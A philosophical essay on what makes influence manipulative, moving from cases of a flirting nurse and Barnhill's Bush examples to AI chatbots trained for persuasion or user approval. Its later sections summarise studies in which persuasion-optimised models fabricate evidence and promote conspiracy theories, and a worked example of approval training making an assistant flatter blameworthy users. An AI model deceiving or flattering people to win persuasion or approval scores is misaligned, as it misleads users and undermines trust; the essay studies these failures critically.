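We can suppose that Jim guessed what Huck was about to do and called out to stop him. Jim would then be trying to give Huck a desire that conflicts with Huck's own judgement, as the nurse does with the first patient. But Jim only reminded Huck that they were friends, which is an excellent reason not to betray someone, so it would be strange to call this manipulation. Noggle could reply that the influencer's view of the ideals is what counts, and that Jim may not think desires should match mistaken beliefs. But the nurse may not think so either, in which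 case Noggle can no longer say that she acts manipulatively.

Huck and the first patient both do the right thing against their own judgement, but only Huck does it because of what makes it right. An objective theorist should therefore say that the patient's desire is faulty because of its basis, not because it conflicts with what he believes. The Mistake Account, which treats acting against one's own judgement as a mistake, may have to count Jim as a manipulator unless it makes the same distinction.

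### Barnhill's President Bush

Barnhill explains the nurse's case through self-interest. She develops the explanation in a series of fictional examples about President George W. Bush. In the first, inspired by a remark that Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side* attributes to Colin Powell, Bush is unsure whether to approve torture at Guantanamo, warrantless wiretaps and the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney tells him that he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions others avoid because they are too worried about their popularity. Bush is insecure and needs to think of himself as a tough guy, so he approves the policies. Barnhill says that Cheney manipulates him.

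In the second example, the adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that tough-looking decisions will make him popular and get him re-elected. Bush wants to be re-elected and approves the same policies. Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation, because Rove is only giving Bush information and advice.

At this stage, however, Barnhill defined manipulation as intentionally and directly making someone fall short of the manipulator's ideals, without lying or simply overpowering the person's will. A man who invades a country to keep his job is far too self-interested and feels too little guilt. If Rove recognises ideals of appropriate self-interest and guilt, he has made Bush fall short of them. Barnhill calls this the mirror image of the father's guilt trip about Brazil, which makes Janice feel too much guilt and neglect her own interests.

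Barnhill first tries adding that the target must fail to act in her own best interests. This excludes Rove, but it also excludes the nurse, whose patient does what is best for him.

Barnhill then tries exempting any influence that makes a person's motives more self-interested. This gives the right verdict on both cases. It exempts Rove, who turns up what she calls the self-interest dial, but not the nurse, because a man who takes a pill to please someone isn't thinking of his own good. Barnhill finds a problem in another case. Bush went to Yale and feels an intense competitive malice towards Princeton graduates. Rove thinks re-election would be good for Bush and worries that he isn't trying hard enough, so he reminds Bush that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Malice isn't self-interest, so the exemption doesn't apply. Yet Barnhill is inclined to call this manipulation only if the malice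 is a hot emotion that Bush can't fully control, and not if it is a settled part of his character that he keeps under control.

Her explanation is that controlled malice, unlike uncontrolled malice, tends to serve a person's interests. She therefore says that a manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest".

In the last example, Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent. He stirs up Bush's controlled malice so that voters will see it in a debate and desert Bush. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation, even though such malice usually benefits the person who feels it. She therefore adds a clause to her definition for cases where the effect is likely to be against the target's interest in the present context. She kept this clause and the original one in the definition she published in 2014.

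| What moves the target | Usually serves his interests? | Serves them this time? | Barnhill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to be re-elected | Yes | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Controlled malice, stirred up by a loyal Rove | Yes | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Uncontrolled malice, stirred up by a loyal Rove | No | Perhaps | Manipulation |
| Controlled malice, stirred up by a disloyal Rove | Yes | No | Manipulation |
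| Wanting to please the nurse | No | Yes | Manipulation |

### What the word "typically" explains

The nurse's act is still manipulative because of how that sort of influence usually turns out. People who make medical decisions to please whoever is charming them presumably tend to fare badly, even though this patient doesn't.

But it is unclear how broadly to define this sort of influence. Suppose a hospital discovers that flirting works and permits it only for drugs that patients badly need. On its wards, taking a pill to please a nurse is nearly always good for the patient. If we count only what happens on the wards, the nurses manipulate their patients less and less as the hospital's record improves, which seems wrong. If we count life in general, whether a nurse manipulates her patient depends partly on how salesmen and flatterers behave elsewhere, which seems to have little to do with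 what she did to him.

Barnhill's two clauses also treat harm and benefit differently. Making someone act on a usually useful trait counts as manipulation when the trait does harm in that situation, but making someone act on a usually harmful trait counts as manipulation even when the trait does good. This difference gives the verdicts she wants about the disloyal Rove and the nurse, but without an independent reason for it, the clauses merely record those verdicts.

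Barnhill comes closest to giving one when she restates her account in terms of weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that manipulators play on a supposed weakness. In his example, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and starts playing with his shirt buttons. He protests that he doesn't want to be tempted and accuses her of trying to keep him at home, which she cheerfully admits. Barnhill agrees that this seems to be manipulation, and says that people ordinarily regard sexual desire as a weakness, whether or not they should.

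A weakness is a general tendency, so it makes sense to judge it by its usual effects. A weak lock is still weak on a night when no burglar comes, and the patient's readiness to be charmed could likewise be a weakness even when it gets him to take his medicine.

This gives the word "typically" some purpose, but it doesn't independently support the definition. Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait that tends to lead people away from the ideals in ways that usually don't serve their interests. She then observes that her account of weakness is almost the same as her original definition, as expected, since she put the same condition in both.

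The self-interest clause is more useful for distinguishing Rove from James, who gave his cousin Jacques arguments against God's existence. Each man exploited a bad reason that his target already accepted. Jacques thought that a meaningless life was a reason for suicide, and Bush thought that winning an election was a reason for war. An objective theorist who says that James manipulated Jacques because Jacques acted on a bad reason seems committed to saying the same about Rove. Barnhill can say that James exploited a mistake that destroyed Jacques, while Rove exploited one that served Bush well. If manipulation is something a person does *to* someone, it makes sense to ask whether it harms the target. But the clause is least convincing in the patient's case, because he isn't harmed.

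### Taking the drug for the wrong reason

Massimo Renzo's 2025 theory doesn't need this clause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that a manipulator sets out to make people fall short in responding to their reasons. One way to fall short is to do the right thing for the wrong reason, as the patient seems to do. Renzo also holds that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons instead of bypassing it. The nurse relies on the patient's ability to decide, since she doesn't force him to take the pill.

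It is hard to say which reasons are wrong. Suppose the patient's wife truthfully tells him that she would sleep better if he took his medicine, and he takes it for her sake. Or suppose the hospital pays him ten pounds a dose. Neither her sleep nor the money has anything to do with his heart, but both give him a real reason to take the drug. Neither the wife nor the hospital seems to manipulate him, so a wrong reason can't simply be one that is unrelated to the drug's benefits.

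The nurse's smile might work like the ten pounds. If the patient knows that she talks like this to everyone, enjoys it and thinks it worth swallowing a harmless pill for, he has made a bargain. The objective theorist can say he is at fault only if the smile moves him more than it should, or if he mistakes her joking for real interest in him. This fits the first patient, who didn't think any smile was worth feeling sick for. It also explains why flirting is more suspicious as a way to get someone to take medicine than as a way to get a date.

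Like Othello and Janice, the patient was already falling short before anyone influenced him, because he wasn't taking the drug. Renzo presumably has to look at the particular way the nurse makes the patient fall short, without asking whether he now responds to his reasons better or worse overall.

It also isn't clear that the nurse is trying to make the patient fall short. She would be just as pleased if he took the drug for the sake of his heart. She does intend him to take it to please her, as a means, but she may never have considered whether that is the wrong reason. If Renzo's definition requires her to aim at the fault as such, it will exclude many kindly manipulators. If it requires her only to aim at something that is in fact a fault, it covers her, and it looks much like the objective view with the desire's basis included.

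### Therapy and the depressed patient

A desire can have a cause unrelated to the reasons for it without anyone objecting. Noggle says a psychologist is doing therapy when conditioning a patient's desires to match the patient's own beliefs about her reasons. Suppose a smoker believes she should stop, and a therapist trains her to associate cigarettes with a disgusting smell until she no longer wants them. Her new distaste comes from the smell, not from anything she knows about lung cancer. If a bad basis were enough for manipulation, the therapist would be manipulating her.

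Noggle thinks the therapy seems innocent because the therapist moves her towards the ideal. But she also asked for the treatment, and that may be why it seems innocent. Suppose instead that her husband knows she wants to stop smoking and, without telling her what he is doing, gives her a look of disgust every time she lights a cigarette, until she loses her taste for them. He moves her desire in the same direction as the therapist did, so on Noggle's view he too is doing something like therapy, but many people would say he is manipulating her.

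The objective theorist can explain why her request matters. She chose the treatment for the sake of her lungs, so her distaste for cigarettes goes back to the right reason. She used the therapist to bring her desires under the control of her judgement. Her husband gives her the same distaste, but it doesn't come from any decision of hers. Renzo might not call the husband's conditioning manipulation either, if it works without using her ability to act on reasons, but he would then agree with Noggle for a different reason.

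Gorin's case of a depressed patient falls somewhere between those of the therapist and the husband. The patient has settled views about her medical treatment, but severe depression makes it difficult for her to choose accordingly. Her doctor presents the information in a way that exploits the framing effect, perhaps by giving the odds of survival rather than death, and she makes the choice that fits her considered judgement. Gorin says the wording works here as "a kind of proxy for the rational capacities", but he still thinks the doctor manipulates her.

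Noggle would presumably disagree, since the doctor is helping her to want what she believes she has most reason to want. Gorin suspects, as he did in James's case, that people who deny this is manipulation assume that manipulation is always wrong. That may be true of some people, but Noggle's reason is his definition of manipulation, which doesn't depend on whether manipulation is wrong.

An objective theorist again has difficulty with the basis of the patient's choice. The odds of survival are relevant to the decision, unlike the nurse's smile. But the same wording might have pushed the patient towards an operation that she would have rejected when she was well. If so, her choice matches her considered judgement because the doctor knew that judgement and chose the words to fit it. The smoker connected her new desire to her judgement herself, whereas here the doctor makes the connection without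 being asked. Whether this makes the patient's choice faulty seems to depend on how far one person can do another's thinking for her, so it isn't surprising that people disagree about whether the doctor manipulates her.

### Is it wrong to manipulate someone for his own good?

Someone might agree that the nurse manipulated her patient but think she was right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several views on how manipulation could be justified. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, we should presume that it is wrong, but in some circumstances it isn't wrong at all. The encyclopedia describes Marcia Baron's view as a combination of the two, on which circumstances can sometimes cancel the presumption, and when they don't, other considerations can still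 outweigh the wrong.

We can tell these views apart by asking whether the manipulator would have had a moral reason to prefer another method that worked equally well. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving manipulates Tonya so that she won't go back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. It seems right for him to do it, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help her. This suggests that his manipulation was still wrong to some extent.

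The nurse would probably also have done better to persuade her patient by talking to him about heart attacks. But part of the reason is practical, since a man who takes his pills for a particular nurse may stop when she goes off duty. If he needs only one dose, the preference for an honest talk is weaker, though it may not disappear. If he found out that she had planned the whole thing, he might feel a little foolish, and it would be natural for her to apologise even if she would do it again.

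Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong. The one he calls Kantian is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. This second reason is presumably strongest when people know their own interests better than the manipulator does. The first patient therefore has little welfarist complaint, because the nurse knows more about the drug than he does. If she wrongs him, it is more likely for the Kantian reason. Renzo gives a version of that reason, in which paternalistic manipulators make a person's happiness their own end but don't leave him free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

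*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop draft about well-meant manipulation, questions whether it benefits the target. Its main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's lives to make them happy, for instance by engineering a love affair. According to the draft, a pleasure or other potential good is good for you only if you are willing to have it. You can also be unwilling to have it in a particular way, as when you want to fall in love but don't want your friends to arrange it. On this view, Amélie may not be helping the people she manipulates.

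If this were true of the heart patient, he would gain nothing from the drug, so he would no longer be a counterexample to Barnhill's first attempt, which required the target to fail to act in her own best interests. But the theory is hard to believe in his case. He doesn't want the pill, but presumably he wants to avoid another heart attack, and avoiding one seems good for him however he came to take the drug. The draft's point about unwelcome methods might apply if he hated people trying to charm him, but he smiled, so he probably didn't mind.

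The draft does explain why the person Amélie manipulates can complain even if everything turns out well. Suppose Frank gives Jane sapphire earrings that he has stolen. Jane benefits from a wrong done to the owner, not to her. If Amélie's manipulation only broke some general moral rule, the people she manipulates would be in Jane's position, but she seems to have wronged *them*. The draft concludes that she doesn't take other people's wishes seriously enough. This would also be the most natural complaint for the first patient to make against the nurse, since he had considered the drug and refused it.

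Sophie Gibert has argued, however, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some independent right. Here the obvious candidate is the patient's right not to receive treatment without valid consent, since many medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines consent. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) replies to Gibert that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and notes that her counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Even if manipulation is acceptable in poker, where players expect their opponents to mislead them, it doesn't follow that it is acceptable in a hospital, where patients have not agreed to be misled.

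At the other extreme, Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation isn't even typically bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he counts many ordinary ways of smoothing over awkwardness as manipulation and calls it a "social lubricant". This describes the nurse's joke very well if it merely helped the second patient give in gracefully, but less well if she used it to get past the first patient's considered refusal.

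Gorin's remarks about the depressed patient distinguish these cases more precisely. He thinks the doctor's manipulation isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough at the time, and the doctor is trying to get her to do something she has good reason to do from her own point of view. The man who secretly knew he should take his medicine meets the second condition but not clearly the first, because he could have listened to an argument if he hadn't been so obstinate. The man who had thought about the drug and rejected it meets neither. If Gorin's conditions are right, the nurse owed that man at least a serious attempt to change his mind before flirting with him.

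## A chatbot optimised to persuade that is often right

The nurse flirted because it would get her patient to take his pill. A company can choose its words for the same kind of reason on a much larger scale. It can have a language model draft many replies, test which ones change people's minds, and use those. An AI system is outcome-optimised if its makers train or select it for an effect on people, such as persuasion or approval, rather than for accuracy. It may still produce many true statements, since the truth is often persuasive. An objective theorist has to decide whether the system manipulates people when it persuades them of something true.

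### Scoring replies by how far they move people

A language model can give many different replies to the same message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this variation to make models more persuasive. They collected 56,283 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued with people about politics, and measured how far each person's opinion moved. They then trained another copy of GPT-4o on these conversations as a "reward model", which predicts how persuasive a conversation will be from the exchange so far. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

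That method picks among a model's replies and leaves the model alone. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by giving each attempt a numerical reward and adjusting the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models in this way to act as prosecutors in 1,121 cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another language model played the juror and reported a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was

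r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for setting out the answer in the right format. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 plus the format bonus, whether it cited real evidence or invented some.

Neither score includes a term for truth, so a claim's truth can affect the result only by making the claim more or less convincing to the listener.

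### What the selection did to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each person in the main condition rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50 out of 100 and so counted as accurate. The comparisons below show differences in persuasion and accuracy in percentage points.

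| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with and without selection by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models with and without training to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 and of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| A model told to use made-up information and the same model told to use information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

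Selecting replies for persuasion therefore reduced accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell more with OpenAI's own update of GPT-4o, but outsiders can't see how the company trained it, so this drop isn't good evidence about what persuasion training does. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They also made more checkable claims per conversation, 22.1 compared with 5.6. Of these claims, 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent in the average condition, so even the most persuasive systems were right about seven times in ten.

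The false claims may not have contributed to the persuasion. Telling the model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing a conversation with information. But the instruction was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

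Reinforcement learning had a much stronger effect. Against a stubborn juror who began at 0.1, Wei and colleagues' two main models raised the probability of conviction by 0.49 and 0.37 before training, and both raised it by 0.86 afterwards. Fabricated claims, which the study defines as claims that nothing in the evidence supports, rose from about one per case to more than six. In the trial of Francis Smith, who was accused of murdering a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, one fabrication was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Such a claim might be true by luck, so the study is counting process faults.

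The juror in these trials was a machine, and people might be harder to fool, but there is some reason to think the results carry over. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win sales, votes and attention on social media, found that product descriptions from models trained on simulated customers worked better on real customers. It also reports that small gains came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. But persuasion training doesn't always make a model less informative. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that a small model trained to persuade another model learned to include more information and more calibration. The effect of the training presumably depends on what the listener rewards.

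### More claims than a debater can make

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. They used the prompt that had proved most persuasive in earlier work, which tells the model to provide information, and did not train the models to persuade. The selection for persuasiveness was therefore among prompts. In the first three of their four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a human or an AI. The AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and canvassers by about 7.

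When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI seems to have won by making more claims. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

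### For and against conspiracy theories

An earlier experiment had suggested that persuasive AI might favour the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed, answering each person's evidence with counter-evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

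*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. Meagan Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher says the researchers screened participants inconsistently and a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data of September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, still show belief falling by about 20 per cent. Other work supports the basic finding. The effect held in most of the eight versions of the conversation compared in *Just the facts*, and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found it even when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) extended it to theories about events still in progress in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large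 language models*.

But a model that argues only against conspiracy theories will nearly always be right, so its success doesn't show that it persuades people because it is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 American participants to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The first three of their four studies used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief from 0 to 100.

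| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, with permission to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Telling it to be accurate cut its power to spread them by more than half but did not significantly change its power to refute them. The drop occurred partly because, in 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to defend a theory, it didn't really argue for it, and belief then fell. When it did argue for the theory, it was about two-thirds as effective as it had been without the instruction.

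The fourth study used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to defend, and belief fell by 14 points. So the truth can have an advantage, but only if the developers or the people writing the instructions provide one. Even without one, arguing against a theory produced very large changes of mind more often than arguing for it. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

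### Two topics and one rule

Averages like these don't show what a system does with a particular person, so an invented example may help. A campaign group wants support for policies A and B. It has an accurate and an inaccurate message about each, and has measured how many points each message moves opinion.

| | Accurate message | Inaccurate message | What the system sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 8 | 5 | The accurate message |
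| Topic B | 6 | 9 | The inaccurate message |

The group's system always sends the message with the larger effect, so it tells Anna the truth about A and misleads Ben about B. It gains 17 points across the two topics. A system that always told the truth would gain 14, and so would one that always misled.

On the objective view, only Ben is manipulated if we judge each result separately, since he has a false belief and Anna doesn't. But the same rule chose both messages without regard to truth, so if we judge the rule instead, we find the same fault in both cases.

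The conspiracy studies include something close to Anna's case. The fact-checking model that Costello and colleagues used rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories as false but 2 per cent as true. A few people therefore talked to a model that was told to promote their theory, and often allowed to lie, when the theory was true.

The case for judging the rule is that Anna heard the truth only incidentally. If the inaccurate message about A had moved people by 9 points, the system would have sent her that one. The difference between her and Ben comes from what audiences happen to find convincing. It seems strange for that to determine whether the system manipulates someone, since it applies the same formula to both.

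However, Anna can reply that she received good evidence and believed it for good reasons. Her reply also gives us reason to doubt the word "incidentally". Perhaps the accurate message about A persuaded people more because they could see how well the evidence supported it. The strength of the evidence would then help explain why the system sent it. Helen's insurance agent was in this position, since she checked his figures and bad ones would not have persuaded her.

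Whether Anna is like Helen depends on what made the message effective.

### What moved Anna?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of why more claims persuade more people, but they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds compelling. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

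The objective theorist's verdict depends on which of these explanations is right. On the first two, Anna could be responding to the evidence itself, and if that evidence is good, nothing is wrong with how she formed her belief. On the third, she is impressed by the length of the list. Every item on it may be true, but she would have been just as impressed by a list of made-up items, so an objective theorist who counts process faults can say that she reasoned badly. Her case would then resemble that of the planted handkerchief, which led Othello to a true belief by a poor inference.

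None of the experiments settles which explanation is right for a particular user. The two studies by Hackenburg's group measured how the accuracy of claims related to persuasion, but they didn't randomly assign people to receive true or false claims on the same point. The instruction to fabricate came closest to doing so, but it barely changed accuracy. In the 2024 conspiracy study, almost all the claims checked were true, which left few false ones for comparison. Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments varied whether the model was told to be accurate, and the results suggest that conspiracy theories lose much of their appeal without false claims. But the instruction also changed which arguments the model used and whether it argued for the theory at all.

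The available evidence suggests that Helen is unusual. Most people in these studies seem to have been unable to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones during the conversation. Anna may still be an exception if she looks up the source or already knows the subject. We should therefore distinguish a careful Anna, who checks what the system tells her, from a trusting Anna, who accepts it because it sounds authoritative.

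The trusting Anna resembles a driver in a well-known example from epistemology. The driver is passing through a district full of fake barns, which are only fronts, and happens to look at the only real one. He sees it clearly and correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows this, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. Similarly, the trusting Anna has a true belief but couldn't have told the message about A from a false one.

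This can't be all that is wrong, because a carelessly edited encyclopedia might leave her in the same position without manipulating her. But the encyclopedia's mistakes don't all favour one side. The campaign group's system sends a falsehood exactly when it wins more support, so its mistakes lean towards the group's conclusion. The objective theorist can therefore say that the trusting Anna has a process fault, and that the selection rule distinguishes the system from the encyclopedia, as Iago's intention distinguished him from the honest friend who mistook another woman for Desdemona.

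On this view, the system manipulates Ben and the trusting Anna but not the careful Anna. Someone who judges only by the rule would have to say that it manipulates the careful Anna too, even though she has the right belief and the evidence for it, and would have rejected the message if it had been false.

### Accurate claims that mislead

In the example, every message is either accurate or inaccurate, but a message can also create a false impression using only true statements, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". For instance, a model might dwell on suggestive facts about a conspiracy and leave out their innocent explanation. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, those in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies.

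Selecting the most persuasive true facts could therefore leave people with false beliefs. The objective theorist can explain what is wrong in that case, since a false belief is a fault even when accurate statements produced it. But suppose policy A is good, and the system persuades Anna of this by telling her about three successful trials and leaving out two failures. Her conclusion is true, and so is everything the system told her. She still falls short of Noggle's 1996 ideal if she fails to attend to relevant facts, and an objective theorist can adopt that part of the ideal without adopting Noggle's influencer-based standard.

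This makes the careful Anna's task harder, because checking the three trials would confirm what the system told her, and she would have to search for the two it left out. A fact-checker's score is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a message belongs in the "accurate" column. Some users who seem to have good reasons for a true belief may have seen only the evidence in its favour.

### Which rule should we judge?

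To judge the rule, we also have to decide what it is. Suppose the campaign group drops policy B and uses its system only on A, where the accurate message is always the most persuasive. The system still sends whatever moves people most, but it now never misleads anyone. Barnhill's word "typically" raised a similar problem for the hospital that let nurses flirt only over drugs that patients badly needed. The problem is smaller here because the group has written its rule as a formula, so we don't have to guess which general kind of influence the system is using.

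The formula alone isn't enough to work out how much harm a rule will do, though. We also need to know which messages the rule can choose from and how well its audience can judge them. A library could use the same formula to choose passages from a well-edited reference book, and its readers would rarely come across a falsehood. The conspiracy studies illustrate both points, since restricting the model to accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and people seemed poor at filtering out false claims themselves.

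The group could also change the rule by penalising inaccuracy. If it subtracts λ points from the score of every inaccurate message, the inaccurate message about B scores 9 − λ and the accurate one still scores 6, so the system will send Ben the accurate message whenever λ is greater than 3. But the system will still mislead people whenever the inaccurate message's lead in persuasion is larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 4, it would do so on a third topic where the accurate message moved people by 6 points and the inaccurate one by 11, because the inaccurate message would still score 7.

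Wei and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind. For each improper strategy that another model detected, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward, equal to a prosecutor's reward for raising the juror's probability of conviction by 30 percentage points. Without extra training on good examples, their two models then used 57 and 55 per cent fewer such strategies, but became only moderately more persuasive, with gains of 27 and 26 per cent. The penalty mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror to update its belief, and had less effect on fabrication and other distortions.

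### A machine that is careless by design

Klenk's view that manipulation is careless influence seems to fit such systems especially well, and his *(Online) Manipulation* was partly a response to people's growing contact with "intelligent software agents". We have to guess whether a human persuader chose her method because it reveals reasons, but we know that the campaign group's system's methods were not selected for that. The system was optimised for a score that counts only the change in opinion. On this account it is careless towards both Anna and Ben, if we set aside whether a machine can have the aims that the account requires.

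The system can be careless without being ignorant. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models to recognise fabricated claims, and the models became almost perfect at it, yet they used about as many improper strategies as before. Similarly, a cynical salesman may know which of his claims are false. A system's ability to recognise falsehoods does not affect what it sends unless its training or instructions lead it to use that ability.

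The account gives odd results when applied to one message at a time. Suppose the group adds a penalty of 4 points, so that both Anna and Ben hear the truth. Ben would have received the falsehood without the penalty, but Anna would have received the accurate message anyway. If we treat accuracy as a rough substitute for revealing reasons, the system now looks careful towards Ben and careless towards Anna, although it applies the same rule to both. Carelessness therefore seems to be a property of the rule as a whole rather than of each message.

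Careless driving works in a similar way. Someone who reads his phone while driving down two streets has driven carelessly on both, even if he hits a pedestrian only on the second. People on the first street can object to his driving even though he didn't injure them. Similarly, the careful Anna can object that the group was willing to mislead her, while Ben can also complain that it did mislead him. The objective view explains Ben's extra complaint more plausibly than it explains what is wrong with the group's conduct.

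The objection to the conduct applies most clearly to the people who chose the score. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on those who build and deploy it. The campaign group in the example had tested both versions, so it knew its message about B was inaccurate before it sent anything. A group that lets a model write thousands of messages and measures only their effect may never find out which are false. It would then not be knowingly telling any particular lie, but Ben would be just as badly informed.

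## A chatbot trained on approval that gives fitting comfort

A company can also train a chatbot to please people. Many assistants have a thumbs-up button under each reply, and the ratings can serve as the reward in training. Suppose Daniel's brother has died after a long illness. Daniel visited him every week but was at home asleep on the night he died, and he keeps blaming himself. He writes this to an assistant trained on such ratings. It replies that this is a terrible loss, that nobody could have known which night would be the last, and that he was a good brother. All of that is true, and Daniel feels better.

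Martin's brother has also died. Martin hadn't visited him for two years, because of a quarrel about money that Martin had started, and he ignored his brother's last calls. He tells the same assistant the whole story. It replies just as warmly that he had to protect his own peace of mind and that he was a good brother. Martin feels better too.

Daniel's comfort is fitting, but Martin's isn't, because Martin ought to feel guilty. The reply to Daniel relieved only the guilt he had no reason to feel, and it didn't try to argue him out of his grief, which fits his loss. But the assistant would have been just as warm to Daniel if he had behaved like Martin.

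Daniel and Martin are in roughly the same position as Anna and Ben, so we again have to choose between judging each result and judging the rule behind both. But this case also raises a problem for the influencer's standard. The campaign group knew what it wanted Anna and Ben to believe, whereas the assistant's makers may have no view about whether Daniel or Martin should feel guilty, and the assistant may have no views at all.

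### From ratings to flattery

In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores each reply. If one reply scores Δ points more than another, the most common formula (the Bradley–Terry model) predicts that people will prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more frequent, with a penalty for straying too far from the system's earlier behaviour. If the system has only two possible replies, the best it can do under this penalty is to change the odds of giving the higher-scoring one as follows:

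new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β).

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means that the ratings have more influence.

Suppose the assistant can reassure a user or gently criticise him. Users who have done nothing wrong prefer reassurance nine times in ten. Users who are to blame still prefer it three times in four, since most people would rather hear that they behaved well. If β is ½, training multiplies the assistant's old odds of giving reassurance by the square of the odds that users prefer it, which is 9² = 81 for blameless users and 3² = 9 for those who are to blame.

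| | Users who aren't to blame | Users who are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer reassurance | 90% | 75% |
| Get reassurance before training | 80% | 20% |
| Get reassurance after training | 99.7% | 69% |

The assistant was fairly discerning at first, but it now flatters most of the people who deserve criticism. If β were ¼, it would flatter 95 per cent of them. Nobody asked for flattery, but the raters' tendency to favour replies that made them feel better was enough to produce it.

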